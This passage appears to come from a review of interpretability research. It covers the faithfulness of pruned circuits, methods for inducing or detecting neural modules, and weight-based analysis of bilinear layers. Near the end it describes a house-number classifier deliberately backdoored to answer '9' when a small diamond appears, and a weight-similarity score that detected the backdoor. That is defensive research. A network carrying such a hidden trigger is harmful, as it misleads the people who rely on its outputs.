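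Mean ablation also has problems, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it normally takes without affecting performance. In early experiments, they found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that the loss of faithfulness is modest because unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation should make circuits look too large rather than too small. This argument would be convincing for randomly chosen nodes, but pruning searches for the combinations with the lowest loss. It can therefore find the rare combinations where unnatural activations help, as Drori's pruning did with zero ablation.

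Their better argument against activation patching is that it can miss a step the model depends on. In the general version of the variable task, the two prompts in a pair have the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Patching a node that copies the name changes nothing, so the method would leave the copying step out of the circuit. Mean ablation removes the name, which shows that the model needs it.

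Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures in that work and proposes also testing pruned circuits with random or adversarial masks. A circuit that works only when the rest of the stream is absent would fail when some of it was restored, so freezing the normalisation would be unnecessary.

Drori tried a simpler measure of faithfulness, ablating each node of the original model separately and checking how many of the 20 most important were in the circuit. All the circuits he looked at scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations that he couldn't interpret, and he suspects that these nodes only keep other activations in their normal range, much as a bias would. If so, leaving them out of an explanation does little harm.

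*Sparse but Not Simpler* also gives evidence that learned masks can find what a model depends on. It trained masks to reproduce the dense vision transformer's own decisions, right or wrong, so a circuit gained nothing from correcting the model's mistakes. The study then deleted 70% of the model's weights and restored some of them. Restoring deleted weights inside each image class's circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, summed over 100 classes. Restoring equally many elsewhere undid at most 42%. The masks had located the right part of the network, though this doesn't show that its parts work the same way in the circuit as in the full model.

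### Which claims survive

The claim that sparse training leads to smaller circuits has held up, although both groups measured size with a method that can find circuits the model doesn't use. The factor of 16 is less certain, because it comes from one pair of models and counts edges, and Drori did not try to reproduce it. He proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that also rewards faithfulness, which could narrow the gap. Drori's sparse models are 8 to 32 times as wide as his dense one, so pruning has more nodes to choose from in them and may be more likely to find accidental circuits. The gap would also narrow if amplification does more to shrink the sparse models' circuits than the dense model's.

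Evidence that doesn't depend on pruning supports the broader claim that sparse weights are easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights in the complete models and found robust descriptions about six times as often in Drori's sparse model as in his dense one.

Gao and colleagues also claim that their circuits are global, that is, each covers a whole task instead of a single prompt. This is true by construction on the prompts used for pruning, but Drori's same-gender prompts show that it may fail when the input changes slightly. Such a failure is less likely for the string circuit because of the checks on ordinary code, and for the bracket circuit because of the successful predictions.

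The claim about testing has weakened the most. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor", and the 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, still contains that claim.

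## Modules and bilinear layers

Training with few nonzero weights limits how many connections a network has, but not how they are arranged. Ten thousand connections would be much easier to study if they formed ten groups with few links between them, because a person could examine one group at a time. Some researchers train networks to form such groups, called modules, and others look for modules in existing networks. Bilinear layers instead simplify the nonlinear step, so a single formula based on the layer's weights gives its output for every input.

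### Structural and functional modularity

A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The weights alone are enough to check this. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) uses a measure called isolation, which divides the total size of the weights inside a group by the total size of all weights connected to its units. Suppose two layers have four units each, and a group consists of two units from each layer. The group has 4 weights inside it and 8 that link it to other units. If all the weights have size 1, the group's isolation is 4/12, or 0.33. If the 8 outside links shrink to 0.1, isolation rises to 4/4.8, or 0.83.

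A network is functionally modular if removing one group of units harms one function and spares another, while removing a different group does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain damage. Testing a network for it requires an intervention, such as removing units.

Neither kind of modularity implies the other. Two completely isolated groups of units might both recognise dogs and cars, so removing either group would harm both abilities. Conversely, a network might represent dogs and cars along two separate directions that each involve all its units. No group of units would specialise, but removing either direction would still remove the corresponding ability.

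### A penalty on weights between groups

The most direct way to produce structural modules is to assign units to groups before training and penalise the weights between groups. Golechha and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2025. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report that this penalty concentrated the weights of fully connected layers inside the groups, but that the groups did not reliably specialise more than those in ordinary networks.

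This is unsurprising, because the penalty depends only on the weights. It is equally low whether each group handles its own classes of image or every group handles all of them. Rossigneux and Haroun also cite Béna and Goodman, who found in small controlled networks that structural modularity was not enough to produce specialisation, which may also depend on how scarce resources are.

### A penalty on long connections

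Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed a method in 2023 that does not need preset groups. They gave every unit a position in space and made long connections more expensive than short ones, an idea they took from the brain. Soligo and colleagues later tested a version of it in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to take. They arranged the units of each layer in a row and placed the rows one above another. A weight w on a connection of length d adds

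λ · log(1 + (d − c)|w|)

to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and c adjusts how much length matters. The logarithm favours a few strong weights over many weak ones. If d − c is 1, a single weight of 2 costs log 3, or about 1.10, while two weights of 1 cost 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

The starting positions are arbitrary, so units that work together may begin far apart. At regular intervals, the algorithm takes the units with the largest total weight, tries swapping each one's position with that of every other unit in its layer, and keeps the swap that lowers the penalty most. Swapping positions changes the penalty without changing the function the network computes. Networks were less modular when trained without swaps or with a penalty that did not depend on connection length.

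The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and controlled an agent on a small grid. Their inputs were the positions of objects relative to the agent.

| Task | Fall in success rate when modules appeared | Reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among moving obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| The same in three dimensions | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to the correct one of two keys | 0.8% | 89% |

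As the penalty grew, the networks divided into one module for each axis of movement. For example, the input for an object's horizontal position ended up next to the outputs for moving left and right. In the obstacle tasks, a strong enough penalty separated the modules completely. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, which makes sense because movement along either axis depends on it.

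To test whether the modules had separate functions, Soligo and colleagues disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a network for the three-dimensional task, and up and down moves by 95% in a network for the key task. The separation was less even with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module then removed 91% of up and down moves, but disabling the other removed only 42% of left and right moves. In the obstacle tasks, the agent succeeded less often after losing a module, but a larger share of its moves avoided failure, so the remaining modules still seemed to make sensible decisions.

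These tasks are unusually easy to divide, because movement along one axis needs little information about the others and the inputs already list each coordinate separately. The penalty also removed about 90% of the parameters, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss in performance came from the modules and how much from fewer connections. In Pong, where the agent moves along only one axis, the same method produced a single module. The small network was still useful, because its strong connections to the input for the opponent's position showed that the agent relied on the opponent following the ball. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent with only a minor loss in performance.

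### Modules that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun criticise the group penalty for lowering accuracy without making the modules specialise. In their alternative, sparse competition, the modules of a layer compete to process each image:

1. Divide the layer's units into groups and compute each group's energy, which is the length of its vector of activations.
2. Keep the group with the highest energy and set all the others to zero.
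3. Convert the energies into probabilities and add a term to the loss that favours confident choices for each image and equal use of the groups over many images.

The extra term is

average of H(q) − H(average of q)

where q is the list of probabilities for one image and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a list is spread. Suppose there are two groups and two images. If both images go to the same group with certainty, the term is 0 − 0 = 0. If both have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If each image goes to a different group with certainty, it is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, the lowest possible value. The term does not use the images' labels, so training has to determine which classes belong together. In the main version, groups can also gain units at one another's expense.

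The table shows results for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The network was a small image classifier with three hidden fully connected layers, and each modular layer had four groups. Mutual information measures how much the choice of group reveals about the class. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most 1.39 with four groups. For the ablation test, each class belongs to the group that most often has the highest energy on images of that class.

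| | Ordinary network | Group penalty | Sparse competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Mutual information, second layer | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy lost on a removed group's own classes, second layer | 32.2 points | 37.4 points | 22.4 points |
| Accuracy lost on other classes, second layer | 21.6 points | 15.5 points | 11.4 points |
| Difference, second layer | 10.6 points | 21.9 points | 11.0 points |
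| Difference, third layer | 6.8 points | 13.9 points | 18.2 points |

These figures support only part of the criticism. Both methods lowered accuracy by about one point on this dataset, but on CIFAR-100 both scored slightly above the ordinary network. In the second layer, removing a group had a more selective effect with the group penalty than with sparse competition, which barely differed from the ordinary network. Sparse competition did better in the third layer.

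The group penalty's main weakness in these tests is that the groups share the classes unevenly. In the third layer, the effective number of groups sharing the classes was about 1.7 out of four, compared with 4.0 under sparse competition. Sparse competition also produced much higher mutual information, but some increase is to be expected because the method trains the network to make confident and varied choices. Better evidence of meaningful modules is that classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. In separately trained networks with four and eight groups, the eight groups also tended to subdivide the four.

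Training with only one active group was necessary for the groups to work alone. In a control experiment with the same extra loss term but all groups active during training, the groups still favoured different classes, but accuracy fell when the researchers then kept only one group per image. Making the first hidden layer modular lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, possibly because early layers compute features that all classes need. Making the second or third layer modular raised accuracy very slightly. Each of these layer comparisons used a single run.

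Mixture-of-experts models instead use a separate learned router to choose the active group. With four groups, a router reached 57.6% accuracy, about the same as sparse competition, and a mutual information of 0.50. With sixteen groups, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for sparse competition. Routing separates the weights that process different inputs, so an unselected expert has no effect at that step, but it doesn't guarantee that each expert has one recognisable function. In a transformer, all experts also write to the same residual stream, where later layers can combine their outputs.

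### Modules in rotated coordinates

All these methods define a module as a group of units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, also look for modules that extend over many units. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result, Qh, into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix:

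- a permutation, which only reorders the units;
- a rotation, which can mix units but preserves lengths and angles;
- a general invertible map, which can also stretch the space and change angles, within a limit.

A general linear map can place two functions on separate axes even when their directions aren't perpendicular. A rotation can't, because it preserves angles. For example, if function A uses the direction (1, 0) and function B uses (0.71, 0.71), they will still be 45 degrees apart after any rotation.

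The main test uses recurrent networks, which update the same units at every time step. Each had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals. For a pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a linear readout from each block could give the answers to its own task. They then ran the network while setting one block to zero at every step and converting the activations back with the inverse of Q. The separation score is

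smaller of the two intended falls in accuracy − larger of the two unintended falls

or zero if this is negative. For example, if removing block A lowers accuracy by 0.6 on task A and 0.1 on task B, and removing block B lowers it by 0.5 on task B and 0.05 on task A, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

One pair of tasks had no computation in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers tried two nonlinear functions: softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and tanh, which maps every input to a value between −1 and 1.

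| Modules made of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a general map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The middle and bottom rows show that the two tasks depend on separable parts of the tanh network's activity, even though no group of units is dedicated to either task. Searching for a better grouping of the units raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from looking at single units that tanh networks lack modules.

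The result depends on the choice of tasks. When one task contained the other, or both used the same comparison between stimuli, the best score was about 0.05 for softplus networks and at most 0.002 for tanh networks. These low scores are evidence against the worry that a flexible enough map can separate anything. Two control experiments on another task, in which ten tanh networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, provide further evidence. The learned maps had an average score of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

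In these networks, removing the block for motion lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to guessing, but lowered accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the remaining block lowered both accuracies to about 72%, so it was not just noise. By contrast, removing single directions that predicted about three quarters of the variation in the motion or colour signal had almost no effect.

The evidence for image and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract presents the separation of content from style, and of syntax from meaning, as a result of ablation, but the experiments on these models tested which inputs had similar activations in each block. In the image model Swin-Base, after a general map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as those in the content block. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 for single units. In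 GPT-2 XL, the blocks for syntax and meaning also separated well after a general map but not at all for single units. In ResNet models, however, style separated weakly under every kind of map.

These results show that the blocks contain different information, but not that the models use it for different functions. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content block and checking whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements don't. Finding the blocks also requires knowing in advance which two functions to separate. One can't rotate the weights of a tanh layer to give each module its own units, because tanh, like ReLU, breaks the rotation symmetry, so the modules allow targeted interventions but don't make the weight matrix easier to read.

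### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Even a small module is hard to read from its weights if its units switch on and off. Bilinear layers avoid this by using multiplication as their only nonlinear step. For an input x, the hidden units are

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where W and V are two weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. A third matrix then combines the hidden units into the output. Gated layers such as SwiGLU have almost the same form, except that one of the two lists passes through a smooth nonlinear function before the multiplication. A bilinear layer leaves out this function.

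Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers should be easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) showed how to split them into simple parts. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and tested it on image and language models.

If w and v are the rows of W and V for one hidden unit, the unit's value is (w · x)(v · x), which equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. Any direction in the output is a weighted sum of hidden units, so it has the form

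xᵀBx = Σ (over all pairs i, j) B_ij x_i x_j

The matrix B lists how strongly each pair of inputs affects that output, and one can compute it from the weights alone. Swapping i and j doesn't change the product x_i x_j, so only the average of B_ij and B_ji matters. Replacing both entries with this average makes B symmetric. Every symmetric matrix has a set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are directions at right angles to each other, with a number λ for each. The output is then

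xᵀBx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on only one direction, and no term affects another. If only a few λ values are large, a few directions explain most of the output.

The simplest example is a hidden unit that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with λ values of 0.5 and −0.5, which gives

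x₁x₂ = 0.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)²

| x₁, x₂ | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit computes AND. A single active input contributes equally to both terms, which cancel, while two active inputs contribute only to the first. A less convenient property, shown in the last row, is that negating all the inputs leaves the output unchanged, because each term is a square. Adding a constant input of 1 lets the layer represent linear terms too, since 1 × x₁ is x₁.

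The formula for a bilinear layer holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, whereas the slope in the four-unit ReLU network described the output only until a unit switched off.

### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. They computed the eigenvectors for each digit's output and displayed them as images. Of the 512 eigenvectors for the digit 5, only a small fraction had a sizeable eigenvalue. The two most important positive ones detected the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the curve at the bottom. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

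The images were clear only when the researchers added random noise to the training data. When they didn't, the eigenvectors focused on a few pixels near the edges, where the network had overfitted, so the flaw was visible in the weights. Without running the network or training an attack, the researchers used these pixels to hand-craft a pattern that made the network misclassify digits.

Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle with a known answer, taken from an earlier interpretability challenge. A network labels an image "true" if it resembles a hidden target image or the target's negative, and the solver has to work out this rule. The bilinear network had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target. Squaring gives the same result for an image and its negative, so one eigenvector covers both halves of the rule. Earlier solvers needed the training data and a hint,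 but they worked on the original network. Pearce and colleagues trained a new one with an architecture that suits their method and this task.

In a language model, the outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meaning, so the researchers first used sparse autoencoders to find output features. They studied one circuit, which they say they cherry-picked, in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. The circuit makes positive words such as "good" more likely when the input contains both a negation such as "not" and features that would otherwise favour negative words such as "bad". Two λ values stand out in the matrix for this output, 0.62 and −0.66. As in the example of x₁x₂, a sentiment feature alone activates both directions about equally and they cancel, but adding a negation favours the direction with the positive λ. These two directions predicted the output feature's activation with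 a correlation of 0.66.

They also tested many features in that model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. However, the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Data is still needed to choose what to analyse, even though the layer itself can be analysed without it.

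Like the singular vectors in SVD, eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, so one eigenvector may mix several features in superposition. Pearce and colleagues therefore do not claim that each eigenvector has a single meaning, and they expect more trouble when many λ values are large.

### The cost of bilinear layers

Bilinear layers are far cheaper than weight-sparse training. Pearce and colleagues trained language models with about 30 million parameters and three kinds of MLP block:

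| | Bilinear | Gated, with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. Each bilinear training step is slightly faster, so the difference almost disappears when training time is equal. These models are small, and faster code for the other layers could restore the difference.

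*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that gated layers remain the default in deployed language models. Converting such a model to bilinear layers seems possible with a modest increase in loss, although the same paper reports that obtaining a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had already tried the conversion on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its gate computes z × sigmoid(βz) with β = 1, and at β = 0 this becomes z/2, which is linear. They lowered β gradually to 0 and continued training, for 400 million tokens in all. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. Nobody has measured the increase for a leading model.

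### Stacking bilinear layers

One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs. A second layer multiplies these products in pairs, so its output can contain products of four inputs, and the output of L layers can contain products of up to 2^L inputs. With 512 inputs, B has about 262,000 entries for each output direction. The corresponding table for two layers has about 69 billion entries and is not a matrix, so the eigenvector method does not apply to it directly. Researchers can still analyse each layer separately, but only in terms of directions inside the network, whose meaning they have to find by other means.

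Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid building the full table. Their algorithm works through the layers one at a time, choosing new coordinates for the connections between them. It then ranks the coordinates by how much they contribute to the whole network's function and drops the least important.

They applied it to a network with three bilinear layers that reads house numbers in photographs. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. In the new coordinates, about 90% of the interactions in the first two layers, weighted by size, were with the constant input, so these layers were almost linear. They could therefore compute eigenvectors for the last layer and trace them back to the image, where the eigenvectors looked like digits. Decomposing each layer separately with SVD did not reveal this simple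 structure.

This success depended on the early layers being nearly linear, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have interactions that are harder to interpret. The computation time also grows with the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it 16 times as long. In their comparison, networks with one to four bilinear layers scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth, although they state in the abstract that their networks are as accurate as ordinary ones.

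In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the same algebra to compare whole networks made of bilinear layers. They compute a similarity score from the two networks' weights. The score is 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, even if their weights differ. It equals the average agreement between their outputs over random Gaussian inputs, but it is calculated layer by layer without using any inputs.

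In one test, the researchers trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on normal images did not reveal this backdoor, because the network behaved normally on them. The score calculated from the weights did change, and calculating it separately for each digit showed that the change affected the output for 9. The score shows where two networks differ but not what the difference means, and a difference on random inputs may have little effect on real ones. The researchers also applied the method to a two-layer language model, but they had to replace the softmax in its attention heads with a product of two linear patterns. An ordinary transformer would need the same change before anyone could analyse it this way.
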